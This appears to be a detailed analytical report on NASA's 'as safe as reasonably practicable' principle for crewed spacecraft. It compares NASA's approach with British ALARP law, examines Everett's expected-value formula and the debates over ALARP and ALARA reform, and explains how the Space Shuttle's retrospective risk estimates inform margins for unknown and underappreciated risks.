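NASA's safety goal allows far more risk than HSE's lower boundary, though the two look like natural counterparts. An astronaut who flies one mission a year at the goal of 1 in 750, in a vehicle whose likely accidents would kill everyone aboard, faces more than a thousand times the annual risk that HSE treats as broadly acceptable. That risk is also a third higher than the 1 in 1,000 that HSE ordinarily treats as the limit for workers. NASA's long-term goal therefore sits near the top of the British diagram, and the case for seeking further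 improvements is much stronger after a spacecraft meets the goal than after a factory reaches HSE's lowest region.

The duty to reduce risk tapers somewhat anyway as a vehicle gets safer. If the risk of losing the crew is 1 in 150 per flight, an upgrade that removes a tenth of that risk prevents one loss in every 1,500 flights on average. If the risk is 1 in 750, the same upgrade prevents one in every 7,500. Because it prevents a fifth as many losses, NASA should accept a smaller sacrifice for it. Fewer expensive measures therefore pass the test as the vehicle gets safer, but a nearly free one, such as photographing the heat shield, still passes.

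In British law, Lord Justice Asquith counted money, time and trouble as sacrifices. NASA also counts technical performance, so engineers can reject a safety measure because it takes up too much of the payload. British law requires a "gross" disproportion before an employer may decline a measure, while NASA requires only that the loss be "intolerable or disproportionate", though it gives extra weight to safety. It is hard to tell which test is stricter in practice, because neither HSE nor NASA gives a fixed ratio of cost to benefit.

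The bigger practical difference is who decides. A British employer may have to defend its decision to HSE or a court, neither of which has a stake in the employer's project. At NASA, the organisation that builds or operates the system (the provider) argues that the system is ASARP, and the acquirer, which also wants the vehicle, judges the argument. As a check, the 2025 guidance from Dezfuli and colleagues requires the acquirer to ask technical authorities whether they agree. These specialists are outside the programme's chain of command but still within NASA.

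NASA's scheme is more demanding than the British one in one respect, because its minimum tightens over time for the same vehicle. A capsule can be ASARP at 1 in 300 and adequately safe when it enters service, then later fall short of the minimum because it has not improved enough. ALARP does not oblige an employer to bring old plant up to modern standards whatever the expense, and HSE's table does not set stricter limits for a plant that has been running for years.

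### Whether a goal without a date binds anyone

Without a required rate of improvement, two programmes can both follow the rules and expose their crews to very different risks. Suppose two vehicles each fly sixty times, and the risk of losing the crew on each flight falls in a single step from 1 in 150 to the goal of 1 in 750. One vehicle reaches the goal after ten flights and the other after fifty. The chance of at least one loss of crew is about 12.5 per cent for the first vehicle and 29 per cent for the second. Both programmes comply, provided that they keep working on upgrades until they reach the goal.

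The moving minimum ought to prevent this, but it needs a schedule. If a capsule still has a risk of 1 in 300 on its fortieth flight, nobody can tell whether it meets the minimum, because the rules do not set the minimum for that flight. The threshold is the only one of the two limits that a young vehicle can be clearly shown to have breached. The goal is weaker still for the companies that build the vehicles, because NASA's commercial contracts required 1 in 270 and left out the goal.

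NASA has ways to hold programmes to the goal. Dezfuli and colleagues want each system to have a risk-informed safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is adequately safe for a stated use. The case covers claims that upgrades will bring the vehicle to its goal at some reasonable point in the future. Reviewers can therefore ask which upgrades the programme plans, how much risk each should remove and whether there is money for them, and they can reject the case if the programme has no good answers. They could still easily disagree about what counts as "reasonable".

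A written schedule would be stricter. Dezfuli and colleagues sketch one in which the minimum level of safety rises over time and NASA derives a matching limit on calculated risk. If analysts discover a new accident scenario that pushes the calculated risk over the limit, engineers must bring it back down or refer the problem to higher management. The handbook also works through an example for missions in low Earth orbit, in which the limit depends on the number of completed flights.

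A flight count is a better basis for a schedule than a calendar date. Engineers learn most from flights and tests, so they may find few of the faults in a vehicle that flies once in three years, however hard they work. A date chosen before the first launch would be largely a guess. NASA could instead require, say, a risk no higher than 1 in 400 after ten flights and 1 in 750 after thirty, and decide beforehand what to do with a vehicle that missed either mark. Analysts might still be tempted to meet a milestone by revising their estimates, so someone outside the programme would need to check the calculation.

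### Whether a goal encourages people to stop

A programme that has met its safety goal has a reason to stop spending on safety, because the human-rating rules allow its upgrade programme to end and its managers will have other uses for the money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1983 draft policy would have given reactor operators a similar stopping point.

Managers might even stop reducing risk without having made the vehicle safer. If analysts revise their estimate of how often a valve fails, a capsule's calculated risk might drop from 1 in 740 to 1 in 760, and the capsule would then meet the goal with the same hardware. The new estimate may be better, but it is no reason to abandon a cheap improvement that was worth making before the revision.

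The ASARP principle applies whether or not a vehicle has met the goal. If an hour's inspection would remove a worthwhile part of the risk at 1 in 740, it would do nearly the same at 1 in 760, and NASA should still carry it out. The principle also continues to apply after a programme has dealt with every improvement it knows about. NASA notes in the handbook that new equipment, technology and tests can create opportunities to improve safety, and recommends that programmes manage these together with their risks. An upgrade that was too heavy or too expensive when the vehicle first flew may be practicable ten years later.

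An ASARP judgment compares a system only with the alternatives that people have identified, so a team that looks for few alternatives can easily conclude that none is better. NASA calls for a comprehensive set, but reviewers cannot easily tell whether it omits an option that nobody thought of. An unmet safety goal helps because managers must keep looking for improvements even after they have judged the system ASARP.

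Once the vehicle meets the goal, that pressure goes away, and NASA depends on engineers to keep looking for ways to reduce risk without a number to reach. NASA could restore the pressure by setting a stricter goal. The handbook's reasoning supports this, because a system that exceeds the minimum and is also as safe as reasonably practicable (ASARP) raises expectations for the future. If a capsule reached 1 in 1,000 at reasonable cost, NASA would have good evidence that a goal of 1 in 750 had become too modest.

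## How to judge whether a system is as safe as reasonably practicable

To judge whether a system is as safe as reasonably practicable (ASARP), engineers compare it with the alternatives and decide whether any safer one would be worth its drawbacks. NASA's handbook has a chart for this comparison and a worked example about an escape pod. In July 2026, someone who co-wrote the handbook proposed a formula for making the choice.

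### The efficient frontier

Suppose engineers plot several capsule designs on a chart, with safety on the vertical axis and performance in everything else on the horizontal axis. Dezfuli and colleagues combine cost, schedule and technical performance on the horizontal axis because a programme may give up some of each to gain safety, though they acknowledge that the true picture has four dimensions.

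Engineers can discard any design that is worse than another in some way and better in none. If one capsule costs $5 billion and has a 1 in 250 risk of losing its crew, there is no reason to buy another that costs $6 billion, has a 1 in 200 risk and is no better in any other way. The remaining designs form a curve called the efficient frontier. Each is the safest available for its cost, schedule and capability, so a safer design on the curve must cost more, take longer or do less.

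The ASARP region is the part of the frontier where safety is as high as it can be without making cost, schedule or technical performance intolerable. A cheaper design on the frontier falls outside the region if it is significantly less safe. Suppose a programme could tolerate spending $8 billion and buys the $5 billion capsule. Its managers need to explain why spending any of the remaining $3 billion would not have bought a worthwhile gain in safety. They cannot justify the choice by saying that it came in under budget.

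The region has no exact boundary. Managers have no agreed rate for trading a year's delay against a billion dollars or a tonne of payload, and plotting all three on one axis hides this. They are also uncertain what a design will cost when they choose it. Under a rule cited in NASA's handbook, a plan is acceptable if the chance of breaking its cost or schedule limit is below 30 per cent, so even the line between acceptable and unacceptable plans depends on a forecast.

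Deciding what counts as "disproportionate" takes further judgement. Taken literally, one of NASA's definitions of ASARP would favour any safety improvement that stayed within every other limit. NASA notes in the handbook that, in practice, managers would refuse a change that improved safety very little for a large sacrifice, even if it stayed within those limits.

To make such judgements explicit, NASA suggests a utility function, a formula that scores combinations of risk and cost according to the decision maker's preferences. In its example, a manager has set aside $20 million for safety improvements to a system with a 1 in 50 risk of loss, twice the threshold. The current system scores 0.40. Spending $10 million would halve the risk to 1 in 100 and raise the score to 0.75. Spending $22 million on a different improvement would cut the risk to 1 in 1,000 but also score 0.75, so NASA concludes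 that the two options are equally good.

The tie is strange, because the larger improvement leaves a tenth of the risk for another $12 million. It arises because, in this formula, the score falls five times as fast with each dollar spent beyond the $20 million allowance. The larger improvement would have scored 1.5 if it had cost exactly $20 million, so the $2 million overrun halves its score. The formula helps reviewers see the manager's preferences, but they still have to ask whether staying within the allowance deserves that much weight against a tenfold difference in risk.

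### An escape pod for the Space Shuttle

The most complete example in NASA's handbook is a hypothetical case set in 1978. Engineers have finished the Shuttle's detailed design but nobody has built any hardware, and they propose adding a pod that could bring seven astronauts home from any stage of a flight. NASA made up several of the figures and adapted others from the Shuttle's history. It also assumed that the engineers already had the kind of detailed risk assessment that NASA completed only after the *Columbia* accident.

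| | Limit | Without the pod | With the pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated probability of loss of crew | At most 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.0016 |
| Probability including an allowance for missed or underrated risks | At most 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.0048 |
| Predicted programme cost | At most $66 billion | $50 billion | $53 billion |
| Predicted payload | At least 55,000 lb | 60,000 lb | 44,000 lb |

The pod cuts the calculated risk by 90 per cent. NASA took this figure from analysts' assumptions about other escape systems, and advises calculating it with a model of the whole vehicle instead. The allowance in the second row triples the calculated risk. The cost limit already leaves two-thirds of an acceptable $200 billion in reserve for surprises, and the payload limit is the 50,000 lb specification plus a 10 per cent reserve.

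The pod brings the risk within both limits and costs only $3 billion, but it weighs 16,000 lb, all of which comes out of the payload. The Shuttle's payload would then be 12 per cent below the specification, even with no reserve. NASA leaves the manager to decide whether giving up that much payload is "practicable" and, if so, whether a tenfold cut in risk more than makes up for it. A manager who decides against the pod must find some other way to reduce the risk.

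That last condition follows from the threshold, since the Shuttle without the pod has nearly five times the risk allowed. If the Shuttle had met the threshold without the pod, the manager could have rejected the pod purely because it reduced the payload too much for the safety it provided.

The pod's weight is also doubtful. NASA estimates a pod weight of 1,650 lb per crew member, based on an Apollo escape capsule design, or about 11,600 lb for seven, but the example uses 16,000 lb. The lighter pod would leave a payload of 48,400 lb, 3 per cent below the specification. A manager who refused a 12 per cent shortfall might well accept one of 3 per cent, so an error in estimating the weight could decide whether the pod counts as reasonably practicable.

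The case for the pod also depends on what the Shuttle is carrying. If the cargo can be divided among flights, like water or fuel, NASA could make up for the heavier pod by flying more often. About 136 flights with the pod would lift as much as 100 without it. If the risk stayed at the level of the first flight, NASA would expect to lose about 0.65 crews in the 136 flights, compared with 4.8 in the 100, but it would have to pay for the extra launches. If the cargo is a single 50,000 lb satellite, extra flights won't help because the satellite can't be divided. The chart shows the pod at the same point in both cases.

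### Everett's formula

In standard decision analysis, an analyst puts a money value on every outcome, including deaths, and chooses the option with the highest expected value. The US Department of Health and Human Services, for example, values preventing one death at $13.4 million in 2026, within a range of $6.2 million to $20.3 million. *An Expected Value Approach to "As Safe as Reasonably Practicable"* (Everett, 2026), a risk assessment conference paper by an Idaho National Laboratory engineer who helped write NASA's handbook, objects that people dispute what this value should be, and the best option depends on it. Everett also thinks that putting a price on astronauts' lives conflicts with the ASARP principle, which treats life as too precious to trade against money in the ordinary way.

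Everett therefore calculates, for each option, the highest value someone could place on the crew's lives and still think the mission worth flying, rather than setting that value in advance. The option for which this value is highest is ASARP.

For a mission in which any failure also kills the crew, the expected value of an option is:

Expected value = P × R − C − (1 − P) × L

P is the probability of success, R the value of a successful mission, C the cost and L the value of all the lives at risk. Not flying has a value of zero, so the mission stops being worthwhile when its expected value falls to zero. Setting the expected value to zero and solving for L gives the highest value that option i can support:

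L(i) = (P(i) × R − C(i)) / (1 − P(i))

The numerator is the mission's expected net benefit, and the denominator is the probability of losing the crew.

The table compares four possible designs for a hypothetical mission worth $10 billion if it succeeds. The last column uses standard decision analysis, valuing the lives of the whole crew at $0.5 billion.

| Design | P | Chance of losing the crew | C ($ billion) | L ($ billion) | Expected value if the crew's lives are valued at $0.5 billion |
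|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic capsule | 0.990 | 1 in 100 | 4 | 590 | **$5.90 billion** |
| Capsule with escape system | 0.996 | 1 in 250 | 5 | 1,240 | $4.96 billion |
| Escape system and heavy shielding | 0.998 | 1 in 500 | 7 | **1,490** | $2.98 billion |
| Escape system, shielding and standby rescue craft | 0.9985 | 1 in 667 | 8.5 | 990 | $1.48 billion |

The shielded capsule is ASARP by Everett's method. Someone who valued the crew's lives at $1,400 billion would think the mission worth flying only in that capsule. Everett calls the figure an artefact of the method and does not claim that the lives are worth that much.

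Standard decision analysis favours the basic capsule, even though it has five times the risk of the capsule with the escape system. This holds even when a crew of four is valued at $0.5 billion, or $125 million each, which is more than nine times the health department's central figure. The escape system becomes the better buy only if the crew is valued at more than about $157 billion.

Adding R to both sides of Everett's formula turns the right-hand side into (R − C) / (1 − P), and because R is the same for every option, the ranking stays the same. The ASARP option therefore has the largest surplus of value over cost per unit of risk, and a safety measure is worth adding if it cuts the risk by a larger fraction than it cuts the surplus. Heavy shielding passes this test because it halves the risk while reducing the surplus by 40 per cent, from $5 billion to $3 billion. The rescue craft fails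 because it removes a quarter of the remaining risk but half of the remaining surplus.

In his conference slides, Everett describes the chosen option as the safest that anyone can rationally justify, which is true only in a narrow sense. The capsule with the rescue craft is safer, and it has a positive expected value if the crew's lives are valued at $0.5 billion. However, preferring it to the shielded capsule would require valuing their lives at more than $2,990 billion, and at that value the mission would not be worth flying in any of the four capsules.

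### Weaknesses of the formula

Everett's method has no stated disproportion factor, the number of times a safety measure's cost may exceed the value placed on its benefit before a company can decline the measure. In Britain's nuclear industry, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), an independent review for the prime minister, the factor is 10 where a proposed installation only just meets the regulator's basic safety level and falls to 1 where it meets the regulator's more demanding objective.

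In the invented mission, the shielding costs $2 billion and removes a risk of 1 in 500. After allowing for the better chance of mission success, NASA would be paying about $990 billion for each crew it expected to save, or nearly $250 billion for each of four astronauts. That is about 18,000 times the health department's figure. Many people would call this a disproportionate sacrifice, although Everett presents his method as a defence against "ASARP creep", the gradual growth of safety demands during a project. The method does not require the rescue craft, but it can require heavy spending when a mission is worth much more than it costs.

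The method requires much less protection for the crew of a less valuable mission. If the invented mission is worth only $5 billion, the basic capsule has the highest L, and the crew flies at a risk of 1 in 100. The astronauts' lives are valued the same, but there is less surplus to spend on protecting them. Everett relies on the safety threshold to rule out risks that are too high. The British duty works differently. Fingleton notes that ALARP does not explicitly take account of an activity's wider benefits to society.

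The mission's value is hard to estimate because much of what NASA does is discovery. Everett suggests calculating the ASARP option for a range of values and seeing where the answer changes. For the invented mission, the basic capsule is ASARP at any value up to about $5.7 billion, the escape system from there to $9 billion, the shielded capsule from $9 billion to $13 billion, and the rescue craft above that. People who value the mission anywhere between $10 billion and $12 billion would all choose the shielded capsule, so they don't need to agree on a figure. But a manager who wanted to save the $2 billion for shielding could argue that the mission is worth $8.5 billion rather than $10 billion, and it would be hard to prove the manager wrong.

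Risks that analysts have missed can also change the ranking. If the true risk of every design is three times the calculated one, the ranking stays the same. But if every design carries the same additional overlooked risk, the cheaper designs compare more favorably, because a safety measure then removes a smaller fraction of the total risk. An overlooked risk of 1 in 1,000 would bring the capsule with only the escape system level with the shielded one, and a larger overlooked risk would put it ahead.

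Like any ASARP judgement, the calculation covers only the options that people think of. If nobody had proposed heavy shielding, the calculation would have favoured the capsule with the escape system, which has twice the risk. Everett accepts that a claim to be ASARP needs a "reasonable, sustained, and proactive search" for the safest practical alternatives throughout a project. He says engineers must at least consider established good practice, including the best available technology, but he does not require them to adopt it. HSE, by contrast, normally treats recognised good practice as the baseline that an employer must meet.

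The formula is therefore most useful as a check on a judgement that people have to make anyway. To use it, managers must state what they think the mission is worth. The formula can rule out a design that is plainly too cheap for a valuable mission, but the remaining designs may differ by less than the uncertainty in the figures.

### Recent criticism of ALARP and ALARA

Everett presented his method as timely because nuclear regulators were reconsidering two similar principles, ALARP and "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which governs radiation doses. He quoted the complaint that rules on good practice have become "far too prescriptive" and credited it to both the Idaho National Laboratory and the British review. The article he cited, *What Future for the ALARA Principle?* (2026), in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, attributes those words only to the British review,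 whose complaint differs from the laboratory's.

John Fingleton, the economist who led the British review, thinks ALARP works when people apply it sensibly, but he complains that companies and regulators have turned it into a ratchet. Regulators treat good practice as a starting point for discussion, but companies tend to read it as a list of requirements because complying looks easier than arguing. When a new plant goes further than the last, its features become good practice for the next one, even if the risk has not changed.

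Fingleton gives the example of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, an established design whose developer sought British approval. Some inspectors objected to the position of its spent fuel pool, citing a limit on lifting heights at Sizewell B, a reactor of a fundamentally different design. One alternative required a 230-metre ramp. The regulator eventually accepted the original layout, after the dispute had taken a good deal of time and money. The developer also added expensive filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. These cases illustrate the problem well but do not show how common it is, and Fingleton does not cite the evidence behind them, partly so that people in the industry could speak openly.

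His argument about dose targets is easier to check. HSE treats a 1 in a million annual risk of death as broadly acceptable. Under the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose, however small, one sievert of radiation adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of a fatal cancer. Dividing the acceptable risk by the risk per sievert gives 0.02 millisieverts a year, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation uses as its objective for people living near a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year from all sources, mostly natural background radiation and medical procedures. Officially, the objective only marks where inspectors stop pressing for further reductions, as the boundary of HSE's lowest region does, but Fingleton found that both sides treat it as a target to reach.

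Fingleton wants ministers to direct regulators to treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there are "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". He rejected a "safe harbour", a fixed dose at which a risk would automatically count as ALARP, though his presumption would often have the same effect. He also wants companies to use more cost-benefit analysis, and Parliament to replace the gross disproportion test with one of proportionality. That test would take into account, among other things, whether a safety measure might prevent a desirable activity, much as Everett's formula includes the mission's value.

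The lawyer Nail (2025) points out in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that the change could affect much more than reactors, because the test comes from general health and safety law. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government accepted Fingleton's recommendations in principle but planned a milder reform. It promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, consult on how to do so without reducing protection, and keep both the linear no-threshold model and the legal dose limits. It also promised an expert panel on how the nuclear sector should interpret tolerable risk, and asked regulators to publish revised guidance in December 2026.

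American critics want to go further. In a July 2025 paper, summarised by Nuclear Engineering International, the director of the Idaho National Laboratory, where Everett works, and his co-authors propose keeping the annual limit of 50 millisieverts for workers and abolishing every ALARA requirement below it. They argue that regulatory guidance has turned an ideal into a binding duty to cut doses whatever the expense. As evidence that the system is "overly effective", they note that 58 per cent of monitored workers at commercial light-water reactors received no measurable dose in 2022. That figure could equally result from a successful safety programme. To show waste, they would need to compare the cost of the reductions with the harm prevented.

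*Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos* (Campbell, Jochim and Noble, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy told its staff in a January 2026 memo that it would eliminate ALARA. It also quotes a news report from later that month that described ALARA as still the department's standard. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* describes a proposal by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to remove the principle from its regulations in favour of a graded approach. The society reports that the proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 15 July 2026. Everett's slide declaring that "ALARA is out", shown at a conference later that month, was therefore premature.

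Defenders of ALARA reply that its critics misdescribe it. In the American Nuclear Society's *Don't scrap ALARA—modernize it* (2026), George Joslin and three co-authors say it is a way of optimising and does not require minimising dose at any cost. They note that the NRC's rule takes economic, technological and societal factors into account. If operators do reduce doses regardless of expense, they argue, the fault lies in how regulators and companies apply the rule, and clearer guidance might fix the problem while keeping the principle.

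The other main reply is that two large, continuing studies of radiation workers have so far found that the risk of some cancers rises in proportion to total dose, even at low doses. Researchers have not established a dose below which the risk is zero. Katy Huff, a former head of nuclear energy at the Department of Energy, argued in January 2026 that loosening the rules without new evidence would not speed up nuclear power, the American Nuclear Society reports. Evidence of a small risk at low doses means that a regulator who sets a single limit and requires no reductions below it is accepting some avoidable harm, but it does not show that every reduction is worth its cost.

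Fingleton's presumption would lead to little loss of safety at the broadly acceptable level, but a similar presumption at NASA's safety goal could lead to a great deal because the remaining risk there is far larger.

The ratchet is a closer parallel. British regulators lowered their dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although their estimates of the risk had hardly changed. NASA likewise expects more of new systems as earlier ones become safer. Spaceflight still has serious dangers that these rising expectations can help remove, but if spacecraft ever become as safe as reactors, Fingleton's objection will apply to them too.

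## How calculated risk is compared with the threshold when some risks are unknown

NASA's thresholds limit a spacecraft's actual risk, but a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can add up the risk only from accident scenarios that analysts have listed. A spacecraft may therefore appear to meet a threshold when its actual risk exceeds it. According to Dezfuli and colleagues, NASA expects its thresholds to cover the scenarios that analysts have missed too.

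To allow for those scenarios, they propose to set aside part of the tolerated risk as a safety performance margin and require the calculated risk to fit within the rest. The size of the margin depends on how much risk analysts usually miss. The best evidence of this comes from the Space Shuttle, whose risk NASA recalculated after thirty years of flying.

### Unknown and underappreciated risks

Dezfuli and colleagues call the risk missing from the calculation unknown and underappreciated (UU) risk. Unknown scenarios are ones nobody has thought of. Underappreciated scenarios are ones engineers have thought of but whose likelihood or severity they underestimate, because they misunderstand how the accident would happen. UU risk excludes scenarios that analysts have not studied in detail, since a more thorough PRA would deal with them. By this definition, both Shuttle accidents came from underappreciated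 risks.

UU risks often involve unintended interactions between parts. A PRA is good at finding combinations of failures that spread through a vehicle's intended connections, such as a pump failure that starves an engine of fuel. But foam from the Shuttle's fuel tank could damage the edge of its wing, even though the two had no designed connection. Testing one subsystem at a time rarely reveals such interactions, and flying the whole vehicle under real conditions costs too much to repeat often.

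NASA's assessment of the Cassini probe, which carried plutonium past the Earth in 1999 on its way to Saturn, shows how far an estimate can differ from experience. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that NASA put the chance of an accident during the fly-by at less than one in a million. NASA estimated the chance that software errors would send the probe off course at 3 in 1 trillion, and the chance that errors in navigational design would do so at 7 in 10 billion.

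Cassini passed Earth safely. A few weeks later, NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter burned up in the Martian atmosphere. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) explains that one organisation had written its flight software for metric units while another was entering thruster data in imperial units. The orbiter's loss does not reveal Cassini's true risk, but it shows that NASA had no basis for putting the probability of such errors at a few in a trillion.

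### What the Shuttle's risk turned out to have been

NASA completed its full Shuttle PRA only after the *Columbia* accident. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used that model, including what engineers had learned in thirty years, to recalculate the risk at significant points in the programme, beginning with the first flight. For each point, Hamlin adjusted the model to match the Shuttle's design at the time.

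By this method the risk of losing the crew was 1 in 12 on the first flight, according to the figures that Benjamin and colleagues reproduce, and about 1 in 90 at the end. Estimates made while the Shuttle was flying were mostly far more optimistic. NASA lists them in its handbook:

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Risk of losing the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
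| 1983 | Similar approach, with more use of failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | PRA of limited scope, covering ascent, entry and landing | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar PRA, without integration of the vehicle's elements | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full PRA, after *Columbia* | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

The 1983 estimate was the closest of its time but still about three times too low. Analysts in the 1990s had better methods but left out parts of the mission and the vehicle.

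The risk also fell in steps, mostly after the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents had exposed its main sources. Hamlin found no appreciable improvement over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not addressed those sources. The redesign after *Challenger* cut the total risk by about 40 per cent, and a change to the boosters' nose caps to reduce debris damage cut it by a further 53 per cent.

The total risk also rose by about 80 per cent when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, to comply with a federal directive, and debris struck the Shuttle more often. Vent holes in the foam later cut the risk by more than half. Compounding these changes from 1 in 10 just before *Challenger* gives about 1 in 20 after the foam problem and 1 in 43 after the vent holes. On those figures, the 1998 estimate of 1 in 234 understated the risk by a factor of at least five.

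The retrospective study also explains a misleading figure in the press. In May 2017, Fox Business' *NASA's Latest Capsules Expected to Pose Greater Risks Transporting Astronauts* reported that NASA determined just before the Shuttles stopped flying that the chance of a catastrophic failure was roughly one in nine. NASA did make the calculation near the end of the programme, but the figure was the risk of the first flights. Most readers would take it as the risk of the last ones, which was about a tenth as large. In February 2011 the newspaper Florida Today, quoted by Westgard (2011) in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, reported that a new NASA study put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 on the next 16. A longer extract on collectSPACE, a space history site, attributes the study to the Shuttle safety office at Johnson Space Center, where Hamlin worked, so it is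 almost certainly hers.

Benjamin and colleagues separated known from UU risk by recalculating the risk of the first flight as if neither accident had happened. They replaced the probabilities of a booster failure and of debris damage during ascent with the much lower values that analysts assigned after NASA had fixed those problems. This gave a known risk of 1 in 42, compared with a total risk of 1 in 12.

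The UU risk on the first flight was therefore about 2.5 times the known risk. Dezfuli and colleagues cite Hamlin's study as finding that UU risk was initially "at least three times as large". That figure fits the early years better than the first flight, because by the 25th flight, which ended in the *Challenger* accident, total risk was about five times the known risk, so UU risk was about four times the known risk. Before the 87th flight, total risk was still three times the known risk.

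These ratios could be too low. The "known" risk is what a detailed modern PRA would have found, but nobody had one in 1981. According to the Florida Today story, managers then thought the chance of losing a Shuttle was 1 in 100,000. Both sides of the comparison would also omit any dangerous scenario that never became apparent in 135 flights.

The retrospective estimates of early risk could also be too high. NASA completed the programme's first 24 flights without a loss, which had only an 8 per cent chance of happening if the risk was 1 in 10 per flight. Either the programme was lucky or the retrospective model overstates the early risk, perhaps because analysts who know that an accident happened tend to think it was likely. Even half the estimated early risk would still be about twice the known risk.

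### How much margin to leave

Let K be the known risk, as a PRA calculates it, and suppose that the UU risk is k times as large. The actual risk is then K + kK. For this to stay within a threshold T, the known risk must satisfy:

K ≤ T / (1 + k)

Suppose NASA wants the actual risk to be no worse than 1 in 270 and expects the UU risk to be three times the known risk. The calculated risk can then be at most 1 in 1,080, which leaves a margin of 1 in 360 for the UU risk.

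NASA calls k the margin ratio, and the handbook lists suggested values adapted from the paper by Benjamin and colleagues. The ratio depends on how new the technology is, how hurried the programme is and how its managers behave. The last column of the table below applies each ratio to the space station threshold of 1 in 150.

| Margin ratio | Kind of programme | Main evidence | Limit on calculated risk |
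|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | Shuttle and several rockets after 125 flights | 1 in 150 |
| About 1 | New system, at most mild time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, no significantly new technology | Delta rocket, first 75 flights | 1 in 300 |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule at least level with safety; or significant time pressure and new technology, with safety first | Atlas rocket, first 75 flights; Shuttle, had it begun with the improvements made after *Columbia* | 1 in 450 |
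| About 4 | Significant time pressure, new technology, cost or schedule at least level with safety, hierarchical management | Shuttle, first 75 flights | 1 in 750 |
| About 9 | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, technology well beyond experience | Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, first 75 flights | 1 in 1,500 |

The buffer between NASA's station threshold of 1 in 150 and its build-to requirement of 1 in 270 gives a margin ratio of 0.8. The table gives a higher ratio for every new system, even one developed without hurry from familiar technology. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel doubted in its 2010 report that the buffer was enough, and the standard NASA published four years later supports that doubt.

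The ratios are rough, however, and the evidence for them varies in quality. NASA says the handbook's example illustrates a method and does not argue for particular values. For rockets, NASA compared early failure rates with later ones. The first ten Atlas failures came within 19 flights, a rate of 53 per cent. Benjamin and colleagues put the initial total risk at about three times the known risk for Atlas and ten times for Molniya and Soyuz, which the Soviet Union had developed in a great hurry. For Delta, they judged the two risks about equal, because flights of its predecessor, Thor, had already exposed most of the faults. That would give Delta a margin ratio of about 0, but in their table they cite it as evidence for a ratio of 1.

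They also looked at nuclear power. Three commercial reactors had suffered core melts in about 15,000 reactor-years of operation, or one per 5,000 reactor-years. That was four times the rate a major American study had predicted in 1975, which was one per 20,000. Two of the three accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, so the early rate was ten times the prediction. But three accidents are a very small sample, and two of them happened outside the United States, while the 1975 study was about American reactors.

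Time pressure appears throughout the table partly because of research on human error. In one method for estimating human error rates, a person who never has enough time is five times as likely to err when observing, interpreting, planning or acting.

If the ratio is constant, a builder who reduces the known risk also reduces the UU risk. Benjamin and colleagues defend this by pointing to changes made after accidents. After *Columbia*, astronauts began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also reveal damage from orbital debris. An escape system is an even better example because it can save the crew from an exploding rocket whatever caused the explosion.

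They acknowledge that the argument fails for narrow fixes. If engineers replace a valve that tends to stick, they remove that scenario but probably do nothing about the ones they have missed. The formula still credits the builder with reducing both known and unknown risk. With a margin ratio of 3, a fix that removes 1 in 2,000 of calculated risk counts as removing 1 in 500 of actual risk.

The formula also makes it easier for a vehicle to meet its limit when the analysis is incomplete. If analysts leave out a class of accident, the calculated risk falls, even though the risk they have missed has grown. NASA guards against this by saying that the ratios do not apply to a PRA of limited scope that deliberately neglects important sources of risk. An acquirer who relies on the ratios must therefore check what the PRA covers before looking at the total risk it calculates.

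### How the margin shrinks with flights

NASA's calculation for a new crewed vehicle in low Earth orbit starts with the Shuttle's known risk at the first flight, rounded to 0.02, and doubles it to 0.04 to allow for UU risk. NASA then takes a fifth of that, because a study at its Ames centre found that an escape system would save the crew in about 80 per cent of launch failures that end the mission. The result, 0.008 or 1 in 125, is the threshold. Half of that, 0.004 or 1 in 250, is the first limit on calculated risk.

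In this example the allowance for UU risk cancels out, because NASA multiplies by two to get the threshold and then divides by two to get the limit on calculated risk. Suppose a hurried programme has UU risk four times its known risk, so that the factor is five. The limit on calculated risk would still be 1 in 250, but the threshold would loosen from 1 in 125 to 1 in 50. The hurried programme would face the same test while being allowed two and a half times as much total risk. A margin protects the crew only if NASA sets the threshold without considering how much risk the analysts are likely to have missed.

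The example also overstates the benefit of the escape system, which does not help in orbit or during entry. NASA attributes about 23 per cent of the Shuttle's known risk at first flight to those phases. Cutting the other 77 per cent by four-fifths would leave 38 per cent of the original risk, whereas NASA's adjustment leaves 24 per cent. With the higher figure, the achievable threshold would be about 1 in 65.

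Once a vehicle is flying, engineers find and correct its hidden faults, so the margin can shrink. In the example, the limit on calculated risk after N completed flights is:

Limit = 0.004 × e^(−0.0055N)

It falls to the safety goal of 0.002, or 1 in 500, after about 125 flights. If the limit on actual risk also falls exponentially, from 1 in 125 to the same goal, the margin shrinks as follows:

| Completed flights | Limit on actual risk | Limit on calculated risk | Share of tolerated risk held as margin |
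|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 250 | 50% |
| 50 | 1 in 220 | 1 in 330 | 34% |
| 100 | 1 in 380 | 1 in 430 | 13% |
| 125 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | 0% |

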